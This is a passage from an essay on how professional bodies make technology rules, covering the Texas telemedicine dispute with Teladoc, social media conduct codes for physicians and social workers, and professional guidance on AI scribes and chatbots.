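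The judge doubted that the rule would add much, because Teladoc's physicians already had to meet the same standard of care as any other doctor in Texas. The board could discipline those who fell short. This is a good argument against a redundant rule, but a prohibition can prevent harm, whereas discipline usually follows a complaint, after the harm is done.

The rule was also narrower than its critics sometimes implied. FSMB's *Brief of Federation of State Medical Boards as Amicus Curiae* (2016) stresses that physicians could still advise by telephone, recommend over-the-counter medicines and prescribe for patients they already had a relationship with. The federation justified the rule partly by the danger that people would obtain opioids by telephone. That danger is serious, but a rule limited to controlled drugs would have addressed it, and Teladoc said it did not prescribe opioids.

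### Why a board can be sued for restraining competition

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. But a state may restrict competition as a matter of its own policy, and courts have treated such state action as immune since *Parker v. Brown* (1943). Licensing boards had often relied on that immunity. A 1998 precedent in the federal circuit that includes Texas protected a professional board acting within its authority, even without state supervision.

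That changed two months before Teladoc sued, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the North Carolina board's eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and they left the market. State law did not mention teeth whitening, and no independent official had reviewed the board's decision.

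The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession has immunity only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises how the board carries out that policy. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and actually use its authority. It cannot be an active participant in the same market.

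The justices were concerned that professionals may be unable to separate their ethical standards from their financial interests, because "dual allegiances are not always apparent to an actor". They therefore did not need to find that the dentists had acted in bad faith. A physician may sincerely believe that patients need an examination and also earn a living by providing examinations. If such a physician's board loses immunity, a court must still decide whether the restraint is unreasonable before finding the board liable.

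Twelve of the Texas board's nineteen members were physicians. The board did not claim immunity when it opposed the injunction, but it did so later, arguing that the state's courts and legislature supervised it. In December 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected that argument. State courts could decide whether a rule exceeded the board's legal powers, but not whether it was good policy. Legislative committees could comment on a proposed rule but could not veto it. The legislature also periodically reviewed whether the agency should continue to exist, but the last review was in 2005 and the next would not take place until 2017.

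The board appealed, and the medical organisations supported it. FSMB argued that a public agency's formal rule needs less intense supervision than private price-fixing. The governor appoints every member of the Texas board, seven of whom represent the public, and about 200 individuals had commented on the rule. The case therefore differed from North Carolina's, where the board had issued no formal rule, but a board can still decide in its members' interest after reading every comment. The FTC and the Department of Justice urged the appeals court to dismiss the appeal or, failing that, to find the state's supervision inadequate.

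The federation's support for Texas is harder to reconcile with its own policy. Under the 2014 model, a doctor could begin a relationship by video with no other professional beside the patient, while Texas generally required one. The FSMB's position is consistent only if it was defending each board's freedom to choose, which is largely how it described its interest in the case.

The American Medical Association and Texas Medical Association (2016) made the best argument for deferring to the board. They wrote that the best way of practising telemedicine "remains unsettled", and that a state should be able to rely on medical experts in the meantime. Physicians are certainly better placed than judges to assess a diagnosis by telephone. But uncertainty also makes self-interest harder to detect, because limited evidence can support a sincere precaution and a self-interested one equally well. It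 seems reasonable to require a supervisor outside the profession in return for the deference that the associations wanted.

No court reached a final judgment on whether the Texas rule broke antitrust law. The board dropped its appeal in October 2016, and the legislature settled the matter in May 2017 by passing Senate Bill 1107. A Texas physician can now begin a relationship with a patient by video, or by telephone if the physician also uses relevant images or medical records. The statute forbids regulators from holding remote care to a higher standard than in-person care. Teladoc then ended its suit, more than six years after the board's first letter.

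### What the 2020 suspension revealed

In March 2020 governments suspended many of the remaining limits because of the pandemic. States waived licence requirements for some out-of-state doctors, and insurers and public programmes paid for more kinds of remote visit. The FSMB later reported a twentyfold rise in telemedicine visits, which shows that a lack of interest among patients or doctors did not fully explain the earlier low numbers. Growth was especially strong in psychiatry, endocrinology and neurology.

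Lifting the legal limits mostly helped people who already had a good connection, because other barriers remained. Counties with lower incomes, less broadband and little previous telemedicine continued to use it far less than others. Older adults, people with limited English and some racial and ethnic minorities also had less access.

These figures measure use and do not show whether remote doctors made the right diagnosis. Comparing patients before and during the emergency would not show this either, because the pandemic changed who fell ill, who avoided clinics and what an office visit involved. A board would have learned more, from far fewer patients, by allowing remote prescribing for a few conditions in ordinary times and counting the errors. The FSMB's workgroup, which was assigned to evaluate the waivers and eased restrictions, chose to make the right to begin care remotely explicit,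 but it also recorded concerns about fraud, abuse and patient safety.

### Where a firm limit had a point

The argument for an in-person rule is strongest for controlled drugs. The federal Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after a teenager who died after taking painkillers he had bought online, generally requires a practitioner to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. The federal government suspended this requirement in 2020 and has repeatedly extended the suspension, most recently at the start of 2026, to 31 December 2026. In January 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration proposed a permanent alternative, a special registration for practitioners who prescribe these drugs remotely.

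Some companies abused the suspension. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder and the clinical president of Done Global, an online company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, over the illegal distribution of Adderall and other stimulants. Prosecutors alleged that the company limited the information its prescribers received, kept first appointments under half an hour and set up automatic refills.

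Requiring in-person visits would have made that business much harder to run nationally. Relying on the standard of care meant waiting for investigators, who made the arrests in 2024, after years of prescriptions. Patients were also unlikely to report the problem, since someone who wants a stimulant and gets it has little reason to complain. Mistakes are more likely to be noticed when the prescription is an antibiotic for a sore throat, because a patient who stays ill will often seek further care.

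But the alleged misconduct involved how the company managed its prescribers, and an owner could run a physical office the same way. In 2014 and again in 2022, the FSMB advised that doctors' pay should not depend materially on giving patients the prescription they want. A binding rule to that effect would cover both offices and websites. It would also be harder to enforce than a required in-person visit, because an inspector can more easily establish whether a visit took place than why a doctor prescribed a drug. For drugs with a high risk of abuse, easier enforcement may justify keeping a firm limit until a regulator has something better.

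### Caution or protection

Defenders of firm limits can argue that patients should not bear the risk of an untested service while researchers find out whether it works. A clear prohibition also protects doctors, who can cite the rule when they refuse an employer's request. These arguments are strongest when the possible harm is severe, hard to notice and hard to reverse.

Critics answer that prohibiting a technology for lack of evidence tends to prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. The figures that undermined the Texas rule came from California, where the employer's staff could use the service. If every state had adopted the Texas rule, Mehrotra would have had no calls to study. Critics also say that a prohibition protects those who already provide the permitted service, and they may make the same charge against laws that allow only humans to provide therapy.

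The Texas board kept its conclusion through repeated defeats in court while its evidence remained thin. Protectionism could explain that, but so could the ordinary reluctance of experts to believe that part of their routine is unnecessary, and patients lose the same access in either case. The record does not prove that the board acted from self-interest. Teladoc alleged that competitors' complaints prompted the 2011 letter, but that allegation never went to trial. Teladoc also had plenty to gain, since Texas provided 23 per cent of its revenue in 2014 and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

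### Questions to answer before adopting a prohibition

- Which drugs, conditions or patients does the feared harm concern? Texas restricted antibiotics along with opioids, although the reasons for caution differed.
- Does the profession already accept the same risk elsewhere? The board never convincingly explained why a doctor on call could prescribe by telephone for a stranger and a Teladoc doctor could not.
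- Would the rule still make sense if the equipment changed? The FSMB excluded most telephone calls in 2014 and had to readmit some of them in 2022. The duty to gather enough information for a diagnosis survived both revisions.
- What will people do instead? Some will visit an office, but a patient with no regular doctor may go to an emergency department at many times the cost or get no care. A company may also respond in a way nobody intended, as Teladoc did when it withdrew video.
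- Has someone who disagrees with the rule checked the evidence for it? A telephone call to Mehrotra before the vote would have spared the board its most damaging moment in court.
- Where will the evidence come from that could show the rule to be wrong? If the prohibition covers every setting, the drafters need to exempt a supervised trial or name another jurisdiction whose results they will accept.
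- Who outside the profession can veto the rule? In the United States a board that practitioners control needs an answer to keep its antitrust immunity. An association that only gives advice does not need one for that purpose, but its members have the same dual allegiances.

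## Drawing rules from incidents and comments: social media

The dispute over the Texas rule was partly about how many patients needed more care after a telephone consultation. Committees writing about social media had no comparable outcome data, because a physician's personal posts, such as holiday photographs, are not treatments that researchers test in trials. The committees relied mostly on complaints about particular incidents and on analogies with situations the profession already knew.

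### Old duties in a new place

Most of the advice in the American Medical Association's opinion on social media, adopted in November 2010, extended familiar duties. Physicians were to keep identifiable patient information off the internet, just as confidentiality already forbade them to discuss a patient in a crowded lift. They were also to use privacy settings without relying on them completely, and to consider separating personal from professional content.

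The advice also covered colleagues' posts. A physician who sees an unprofessional one should tell the colleague, and should report it if it seriously violates professional norms and the colleague does nothing. This works well enough for a photograph of a patient, but physicians may not agree on the norms they would be enforcing when the post is a rude joke or a picture taken at a party.

The American College of Physicians and the FSMB took the analogy with offline life furthest in their 2013 paper. They advised physicians to keep professional and social spheres separate online and to behave professionally in both. They also advised physicians to email only existing patients who have agreed to it, and to check occasionally what information about themselves appears online. Before looking up a patient online, physicians should consider why they are searching and what they would do with the result.

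Matthew DeCamp, Thomas Koenig and Margaret Chisolm objected in *JAMA* later that year that nobody can keep two identities apart online, since a patient needs only a name to find both. They thought physicians should ask whether a post is appropriate for a doctor in a public place, whichever account it comes from. They seem right that the two identities can't be kept apart, but their question still depends on somebody's idea of what is appropriate.

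The APA's advisory guidelines on social media came in October 2021, eleven years after the AMA's opinion. They too extend existing duties, such as maintaining confidentiality and avoiding conflicting relationships with clients. By then psychologists had more incidents to learn from, but still no study showing which online conduct harms clients.

### What a count of complaints can support

The best-known figures on physicians' online misconduct come from a survey of the 68 medical and osteopathic boards in the United States and its territories, which Ryan Greysen and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2012. Of the 48 boards that replied, 44 had received at least one report of an online violation. The most common kinds were inappropriate communication with patients, such as sexual misconduct (33 boards), inappropriate practice, such as prescribing without an established relationship with the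 patient (30), and misrepresenting credentials (29). More than half of the boards had restricted, suspended or revoked a licence as a result.

The survey's figures are counts of boards, not of physicians or incidents. A board that had received one complaint in its history counts the same as one that received a hundred last year. The figures therefore cannot show how common online misconduct is, whether it is increasing, or whether physicians who use social media are more likely to commit it.

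The survey shows that serious cases happen and that boards could already punish them. Sexual misconduct, improper prescribing and false credentials were all forbidden before Facebook existed, and improper prescribing need not involve social media at all. The survey is weak evidence for a special code of online conduct, but better evidence for reminding physicians that the old rules apply.

The same researchers gave the boards ten invented cases and asked how likely they were to investigate each. They reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2013 that 79 per cent of boards would probably investigate a physician who posted patients' images without consent, 46 per cent one who made disparaging remarks about patients, and 40 per cent one shown with a drink but not drunk. Boards mostly agreed when a patient had been wronged, but when the complaint was mainly about taste, a physician's risk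 of investigation depended on the state.

Medical schools had seen a similar mixture of incidents. In a 2009 survey by Katherine Chretien and colleagues, 47 of the 78 schools that responded reported that students had posted unprofessional content. Many more of those schools reported profanity than breaches of patient confidentiality. A committee that counts all such incidents together gets a large total, but most of them may never have affected a patient.

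### The retracted surgery study

A group of vascular surgeons and trainees quantified such judgements in *Prevalence of Unprofessional Social Media Content Among Young Vascular Surgeons*, which the *Journal of Vascular Surgery* published online in December 2019. They took 480 names of people who had finished training between 2016 and 2018 from a directory kept by the association of programme directors. They searched Facebook, Twitter and Instagram from neutral accounts created for the purpose and found public accounts for 235 of these people. Two investigators screened each person's posts against a list drawn up in advance.

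The list's "clearly unprofessional" content included breaches of patient privacy, drunkenness, illegal acts and offensive comments about colleagues or patients. Its "potentially unprofessional" content included holding an alcoholic drink, wearing "inappropriate attire", which covered swimwear in provocative poses, and making controversial political or religious comments. The researchers reported that 61 of the 235, or 26 per cent, had posted something on the list, but only eight had posted anything clearly unprofessional.

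In July 2020 the study reached a wider audience, and women in medicine began posting photographs of themselves in swimwear under the tag #MedBikini. They objected that men had judged women's clothes, and argued that wearing a bikini on a beach has no bearing on surgical skill. Others objected to the treatment of political speech, because the examples of controversial topics included abortion and gun control, which doctors have professional reasons to discuss. Another objection was that strangers had gone through young surgeons' accounts without telling them about the study.

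The journal retracted the paper within days, and several of its authors apologised. The editors conceded that the researchers had used the directory without the association's permission, that the ratings were subjective and based on outdated norms, and that a mostly male team had supervised junior male raters.

The researchers had no evidence that the listed content made patients trust a surgeon less or receive worse care. Without it, they had measured how often young surgeons departed from the raters' own idea of a professional. Nearly all of the 26 per cent came from the "potentially unprofessional" part of the list. Better statistics would not have fixed this. A second rater guards against carelessness, but two people with the same assumptions will agree about a bikini photo and both be wrong. Peer review did not catch the problem either.

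A committee that writes conduct rules from incidents can make the same mistake less visibly, because it publishes no list of categories for outsiders to ridicule. It can guard against this by showing the draft to people who don't share its assumptions, an approach social workers tried in 2016.

### How social workers wrote their standards

NASW and ASWB had published their first technology standards in 2005, when Facebook was barely a year old. One standard, quoted by the social work website SWHELPER (2014), required that social workers "shall have access to technology and appropriate support systems". This was an odd duty to place on employees, who rarely choose their office's equipment, but the website's reviewer welcomed it as a reason to press employers for better computers. Allan Barsky, a professor of social work, helped to write the replacement standards. In inSocialWork's *Practice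 Standards on Social Work and Technology* (2021), an interview recorded in November 2017, he recalled that the organisations all considered the 2005 text "very dated".

The licensing boards acted first. In April 2013, ASWB appointed an international task force with members from the United States, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and Wales. The task force met online five times between July 2013 and August 2014, presented a draft to the boards' delegates in Boise that November, and then took comments from regulators only. ASWB's directors adopted the result in January 2015.

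ASWB's *Model Regulatory Standards for Technology and Social Work Practice* (2015) ends with a list of eleven sources, which shows how much the drafters relied on analogy. Eight are codes, standards or policies from professional bodies, including APA's ethics code and the FSMB's 2014 telemedicine policy. The others are an online therapy institute's ethical framework, one psychologist's social media policy for a private practice, and an article by Frederic Reamer, the social work professor who chaired the task force. None is a study of what happened to clients. Borrowing from neighbouring professions is quick and usually sensible, but if the first profession to write a rule guessed wrong, those that copy it repeat the mistake.

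ASWB, NASW, CSWE and the Clinical Social Work Association then appointed a task force of eight, again chaired by Reamer, to write standards for practitioners. Six of the eight had contributed to the boards' model. This overlap saved time, but it also meant that most of the people best placed to question the model had helped write it.

The boards had hoped for new practice standards by November 2015, but the task force did not release its draft until June 2016. The Clinical Social Work Association's *Draft Technology Standards* (2016) gave members until 20 July to comment. The four organisations' own boards were to vote that September and October, with publication planned by the end of the year.

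NASW's *Standards for Technology in Social Work Practice Q&A* (2017) reports "a large volume of responses" from individual social workers, academics and groups. The groups included the Grand Challenges for Social Work, a national initiative that had taken up technology as one of its subjects, and an online network for macro social work, which deals with communities, organisations and policy rather than individual clients. After reading the comments, the task force appointed a five-member advisory group with experience in technology. The advisers reviewed the draft favourably, and the task force incorporated the changes they proposed.

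NASW, ASWB, CSWE, and CSWA's *Standards for Technology in Social Work Practice* came out on 22 June 2017, eleven months after comments closed and about six months late. It has 55 standards, each with a short rule, usually using "shall", followed by an "interpretation" on what social workers "should" do. Barsky told inSocialWork that the drafters did not "prescribe to people what they should do". The introduction is less clear, since it describes the document as both offering "general guidance" and setting "a minimum core of excellence".

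Laura Groshong, a drafter who represented the Clinical Social Work Association, said in Social Work Today's *New Technology Standards Guide Social Work Practice and Education* that "these guidelines will become the standard across the country", because no other document was as detailed.

NASW revised its code of ethics at the same time, through a separate task force chaired by Barsky. NASW's Delegate Assembly approved the changes in August 2017, according to *New NASW Code of Ethics Standards for the Digital Age*. They took effect on 1 January 2018. The revision added 19 provisions and amended 19 others, and most of these changes concerned technology.

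Reamer (2018), in *Ethical Standards for Social Workers' Use of Technology*, compared the boards' model, the practice standards and the revised code, and concluded from their common themes that there was an "emerging consensus" across the profession. The three texts agree on a great deal, but Reamer had chaired the groups behind two of them, and Barsky, who chaired the third, had sat on one of Reamer's. Their agreement shows that a small group of experts held consistent views, but it is weaker evidence that other social workers had come to share them.

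### Searching for a client online

The three texts differ significantly on looking up clients online. A social worker can learn a great deal about a client in a minute with a search engine, without the client knowing.

| Text | What the social worker must normally do | When the social worker may search without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Boards' model, 2015 | Tell clients the policy on searches, obtain consent and record the search | In an emergency, if the search may help protect the client or someone else |
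| Practice standards, June 2017 | Obtain consent and verify what the search finds | For "compelling professional reasons" |
| NASW code, August 2017 | Have a compelling professional reason and, when appropriate, obtain consent | To prevent serious and imminent harm, or for another compelling professional reason |

Suppose a client who has talked about suicide misses an appointment and does not answer the phone. All three texts allow the social worker to search for the client's whereabouts. Under the practice standards, the social worker should also consider whether the police or an emergency team should search instead, and should document the reasons for any search.

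Suppose a social worker is about to visit a new client alone at home and wants to check for a history of violence. The boards' model probably forbids this without consent, because a routine precaution is not an emergency. Under the 2017 texts, the answer depends on whether safety on an ordinary visit is a "compelling" reason. The practice standards' interpretation allows a search when the information "cannot or should not be obtained from the client directly", which may cover the visit, but its only worked example is a client who poses a serious and imminent risk. Home visits are so common in social work that the drafters could have addressed this case, and one sentence would have been enough.

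If a client shrugs and tells a social worker to go ahead with an online search about them, the practice standards allow it. NASW's code, read literally, also requires a compelling reason. The stricter rule has some merit, since a client who depends on a social worker for housing or benefits may not feel free to refuse. But a social worker who had read only the practice standards would not know about it.

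The drafters also covered accidental discoveries. A social worker who comes across a client in a friend's photographs should stop looking once the client's identity is clear, then tell the client and discuss the implications. In a small town this could happen every week, and some clients would find the conversation more intrusive than the discovery itself.

The drafters justified the rule by respect for clients' privacy, and gave no evidence of how often searches had harmed anyone or had revealed a danger in time to act. The basic duty can be justified without such evidence, as can the duty to get consent before recording a session, but how broad the exceptions should be depends on how often searches prevent harm. Clients could have told the drafters which searches they would mind, but the foreword does not mention any clients among those who commented.

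### What the academics objected to

Barsky told Linda May Grobman, the publisher of *The New Social Worker*, that the drafting was "not without controversy and spirited conflict". The task force's foreword lists some of those who commented on the draft but not what they wanted. The published criticism from academics mostly concerns the final text, so it shows which objections remained after the consultation.

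Grobman quotes Stephen Cummings of the University of Iowa, who welcomed the section on boundaries but found the standards "deeply clinical to the detriment of macro-level practice". The number of rules gives this criticism little support. Of the 27 standards on delivering services, 13 concern communities, organisations, administration and policy, whereas the boards' model has no separate section on these subjects. The macro network's comments did not create that part of the text, because the Clinical Social Work Association's notice of June 2016 already listed macro social work among the draft's subjects. The criticism is stronger on content, because several of the macro standards repeat clinical concerns about boundaries and confidentiality in a new setting. An organiser who wants to know how to run an online campaign well will mostly find warnings about honesty and respect.

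In 2018, a group of educators objected that the standards had a "mostly risk-averse and micro-practice focus", to quote the summary of their document in Knowledge Mobilization for Settlement's *Technology in Social Work Education* (2021). The educators wrote their own interpretations of all twelve standards on education and supervision, drawing attention to what technology could do well.

The educators' charge of risk aversion is only partly fair. In the standard on informed consent, the drafters list seven possible benefits of electronic services and four possible risks. (One of the four, "prevention of unauthorized use or unethical purposes", is surely not a risk, but nobody corrected it during public comment or review by the advisers and four boards of directors.) The charge is fairer for social media. In the standard on boundaries, the drafters tell social workers to keep clients away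 from their personal pages and warn that belonging to the same online group as a client may cause confusion, including in groups based on race, disability, sexual orientation and recovery from addiction. They mention no benefit from such contact.

That warning most burdens social workers who belong to small communities. A deaf social worker may belong to most of the same local deaf groups as potential clients, a problem hearing colleagues seldom face. The drafters limited the duty to relationships likely to create a conflict of interest, and they acknowledged social workers' freedom of speech, which the boards' model had not mentioned. Even so, the surgery study is a reason to ask who is disadvantaged by a rule about appropriate distance.

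Some academics doubted that rules were the right tool. *The Ethics Challenge* (Young, McLeod and Brady, 2018) proposed moving the discussion "away from concretely defined rules and guidelines" and teaching students to judge online material for themselves. Digital literacy scores rose by roughly a quarter among the 76 students who completed surveys before and after a course that used social media. But the students rated themselves and the study had no comparison group, so the gain may partly reflect greater confidence or a semester's maturing. The study also did not test whether the students behaved more ethically with clients. Training probably complements rules well, but this study gives little reason to replace rules with training.

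### Running a consultation

Like complaints, comments come only from people who choose to send them. An open call mostly reaches association members and organised groups. It tends to miss busy front-line staff, and a 30-day window in June and July will also miss academics on leave. Clients seldom hear of it; the social work drafters posted their text on NASW's website, where few clients would have had reason to look.

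A committee could pay a dozen clients for an afternoon to discuss the three or four rules that affect them most, beginning with the search rule, without asking them to read 55 standards. It should do the same with practitioners whose lives differ from those of its members before it decides what counts as an inappropriate friendship or photograph.

A committee also needs to know who has commented. In a 2026 call for comments on draft standards for workplace safety, NASW asks people to state their professional background, which lets the drafters see whether, for instance, anyone from child protection has replied. This request only suits people who have a profession. That is reasonable for workplace safety, but the same wording would discourage clients from commenting on rules about clients.

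The committee should give little weight to how many comments make the same point, since a hundred copies of one letter show that a group is well organised. A single comment can expose a real defect, as the college coordinator's warning about trainees did for California's telehealth rule. The committee should sort comments by the problem they identify and answer each problem once.

Drafters can publish the old wording beside the new, with the objection that prompted each change and their reasons for rejecting other objections. California law requires its licensing boards to summarise objections and respond to them, so anyone can trace how the residency clause was removed from the telehealth rule. Associations are free to disclose less, and NASW, ASWB, CSWE, and CSWA state in their foreword only that the task force discussed every comment and revised the draft "accordingly". A social worker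 whose suggestion was not adopted could not tell from this whether the task force had rejected it on its merits or misunderstood it.

Several signs suggest that a body is consulting for form's sake:

- It has already scheduled the vote, too soon after the deadline for anyone to rewrite the text.
- It invites comments on wording after settling the scope and the main rules.
- It brings in people with relevant expertise only to approve a finished draft.
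- It reports how many comments it received, or how carefully it read them, but identifies nothing that it changed.

The 2016 consultation shows traces of all four. The vote was due about two months after comments closed, the subjects were already fixed, the technology advisers joined late, and the foreword lists no changes. But the task force let its deadline slip by half a year and appointed the advisers because of the comments. A body that only wanted approval probably wouldn't have done either. More likely, the committee was sincere but failed to keep a public record of its reasoning.

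A narrower question can be easier for outsiders to answer. A client who has little to say about the structure of a code can still say whether a social worker should have looked at their Facebook page. In August 2025 Social Work England, the regulator for England, opened a consultation on draft guidance about communicating online (*Share your feedback on our proposed guidance for communicating online*, 2025). The guidance is meant to help social workers apply existing professional standards.

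## Advising on AI chatbots and AI tools

Rules on social media govern what professionals do online. With AI, professional bodies both advise members on software the members choose, such as AI scribes, and warn the public about chatbots that people use for emotional support with no professional present. A licensing board can discipline a psychologist who signs an inaccurate AI-drafted note, but it has no power over ChatGPT, and the psychologist may never learn that a client confides in the chatbot.

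### Members' own tools

In *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), APA's Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee tells psychologists to put patient safety first, protect privacy, promote equity and maintain their competence when they use AI. According to Talbot's (2025) summary on a software vendor's website, *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice*, the committee also called for openness with clients, validated tools and human oversight.

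Physicians have the FSMB's 2024 report and a series of AMA policies, the latest from June 2026. Psychologists in Australia have new guidelines from their national association, which it describes in the Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice*. The Global Psychology Alliance, an international network of psychologists, has ten principles, set out by Clinton, Elgier and colleagues (2026), in *Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Psychology*. They credit participants from more than 80 countries, but the survey behind the principles had 20 responses. (A link in their section on informed consent carries the tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so somebody probably used it to find a source.)

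| Text | Consent | Checking | Privacy | Bias | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA guidance | Be open with clients | Validate the tool and oversee its output | Protect client data | Use safeguards | The psychologist's judgement comes first |
| FSMB report | Obtain consent before using a tool in a patient's care | Review AI-drafted records; have a reason for following or rejecting advice | Know the tool's security measures | Make reasonable efforts to find and address bias before use | The physician is "ultimately responsible" |
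| AMA policies | Disclose the use of AI | Keep the physician as decision-maker | Developers should build in privacy | Identify and reduce bias | Physicians' liability should be limited |
| Australian Psychological Society guidelines | Obtain written consent for each tool | Verify outputs and audit tools regularly | Keep client data out of training | Judge whether outputs suit the client | The psychologist is "solely responsible" |
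| Global Psychology Alliance principles | Explicit consent, with an opt-in for individual data | Have enough expertise to oversee outputs | Seek documentation of data practices | Identify, evaluate and reduce bias | Psychologists share it with "other stakeholders" |

The Australian guidelines have the strictest rule on consent. Gemma Sharp, their lead expert, argues that a scribe, a therapeutic assistant and a digital mood diary carry different risks, so a client's general consent to "AI use" means very little. But Sharp finds clients "almost too willing to give consent", and separate forms may not solve that, because a client who signs one without thinking may sign four the same way. The more useful advice is for practitioners to explain where the data goes, ask whether the client is still comfortable, and ask again later.

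The Australian Psychological Society restricts the guidelines to its members, so clients and psychologists outside the society can't read what psychologists should be telling their clients. This is awkward because an expert witness might one day cite the guidelines as good practice for the whole profession.

The sharpest disagreement is over who is responsible for mistakes. FSMB wants physicians held accountable for "any harms that occur". The AMA, which represents physicians, wants to limit their liability, Imaging Technology News reported. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that liability belongs with whoever can best reduce the risk, which in many cases will not be the physician.

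The two positions are partly compatible, because discipline and compensation are separate. A board could discipline a physician for signing a note without reading it, and a court could make the developer pay for a defect that no reader could have caught. But FSMB's wording makes no exception for such defects.

FSMB also expects physicians to have their own reasons for following or rejecting an AI tool's recommendation. A physician who follows it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well, and one who departs from it should document why and be prepared to defend the decision. These expectations guard against blind obedience, but they make consulting AI riskier than not consulting it, since a physician who never consults it has nothing to explain. Some physicians will probably consult AI without recording that they did.

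For "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, FSMB expects physicians to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output. Few physicians could do this for a large language model, and the model's own explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. FSMB also asks physicians to explain why following or ignoring the output meets the standard of care. This second requirement would have been enough on its own, since a physician can meet it using the patient's symptoms and test results.

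Several texts from 2026 mostly add emphasis rather than new duties. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) emphasizes "clinical integrity and professionalism". The first of Cooper and colleagues' six principles is that AI augments humans and does not replace them. ASPPB's *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment* likewise describes AI as a tool and not a replacement. These texts offer little help to a psychologist deciding whether to buy a particular AI scribe.

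The AMA demanded more of manufacturers in its June 2026 policies. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, tools should have "transparent, auditable data" on their safety and efficacy. This puts the burden of proof on manufacturers, who have the evidence, though the AMA can't force them to provide it.

Social workers have the least to work from, because NASW has not yet produced its supplemental guidance on AI. Yet the summary of an article in its magazine, *AI Use is Rising Among Social Workers and Their Clients* (2026), says they have "a duty to comply with emerging ethical standards". For now, social workers have to reason from the 2017 technology standards and the code of ethics.

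### What a solo practitioner can check

Validating an AI scribe means confirming that its drafts are accurate enough for one's own clients and sessions. Of all these duties, this is the hardest for a practitioner to carry out alone, although it sounds like ordinary professional care.

The American Psychological Association (APA) offers some help in its checklist *Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Clinical or Administrative Tool* (2024). Its 15 questions cover matters such as encryption, data sales and whether clinicians sit on the company's leadership team, but not how often the tool makes mistakes. A psychologist can answer nearly all of them only by relying on the company, and one begins "Does the company attest". The question about clinical evidence has a "Not applicable" box for purely administrative tools. A vendor will probably describe its scribe as one, although a wrong note can affect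 later care. In 2025, APA issued separate guidance on evaluating scribes, which is listed in Alliant's *Helpful Links Regarding the Use of AI*.

Working alone, a psychologist could get this far:

- The contract is easy to check. American privacy law requires a business associate agreement with a vendor that handles patient records, and the psychologist can read it and keep a copy.
- Invented statements are fairly easy to catch on the same day, since the psychologist was in the room. A week later, a fluent draft may have replaced the memory.
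- Omissions are harder. Finding them takes a recording or a separate set of notes, and many clients will reasonably prefer that nobody keep a recording.
- Data handling is mostly a matter of trust. The psychologist can read the privacy policy but can't inspect the servers. An outside security certification helps, though it does not cover accuracy.
- Bias is out of reach for most practices, because they see too few clients from any one group.
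- Stability is out of reach too. The company can change the model overnight, and a check from last month then applies to a different product.

A small test establishes little about how often a problem occurs. If a problem does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A psychologist who checks 30 drafts and finds no serious error can therefore rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 drafts without a serious error, or twelve weeks' work at 25 sessions a week. If a tenth of the clients speak English as a second language, they account for only 30 of the 300 drafts, and the limit for them is still 10 per cent.

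Professional bodies are better placed to question developers. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Scribe Tools* describes how a committee of the association sent questions to 31 scribe developers in July 2025 and published the replies. Some companies did not answer, and the association did not verify the answers it received. In the association's *Inquiry on AI Scribe Solutions for Psychiatrists* (2025), PMHScribe was asked how its product handles clinical documentation and replied that its initial evaluations follow the categories in the association's own practice guideline. That reply is useful, but it covers only the note's headings, not whether the text under them is true.

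According to *AMA adopts new AI policy* in Becker's Hospital Review, the AMA has called for an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, to verify algorithms. This need not be expensive for AI scribes. An association could have actors record a hundred scripted sessions, including some with strong accents and some with a passing mention of suicide, and run them through each product every few months. Because the sessions are scripted, the association would know what each note should contain. Practitioners would still have to read every draft, which they can do, but they would no longer have to claim to have tested the software when they haven't.

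### APA's warning to the public

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, wellness apps built on generative AI, and wellness apps without AI. It excludes clinicians' own tools, telehealth platforms and digital treatments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The advisory is addressed to the public, clinicians, developers, researchers and policymakers. A 15-member panel, made up mostly of academics, advised APA on it.

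| Recommendation | What APA asks of clinicians | What it asks of developers or policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on chatbots or apps for psychotherapy | Ask patients what they use and review the advice they get | Close gaps in FDA oversight; forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals |
| Prevent unhealthy dependence | Agree on boundaries with the patient | Prompt users to take breaks; limit the chatbot's memory |
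| Protect users' data | Explain what is unsafe to share | Make the most protective settings the default |
| Guard against misrepresentation, misinformation and bias | Teach patients about bias | Arrange independent audits before release; disclose the main training data |
| Protect children and vulnerable people | Screen for particular risks, such as reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder | Test products for developmental harm; build in crisis protocols |
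| Teach AI literacy | Learn about the apps patients use | Explain what a product is for; fund curricula |
| Fund rigorous research | Nothing specific | Give independent researchers access to data |
| Keep repairing the mental health system | Get training in AI | Fund the workforce and widen insurance coverage |

The AI advisory takes its form from APA's May 2023 advisory on teenagers and social media. Both open with a list of assumptions, then give numbered recommendations, including calls for digital literacy and more research. Both also separate what families can do at once from what companies or legislators would have to change.

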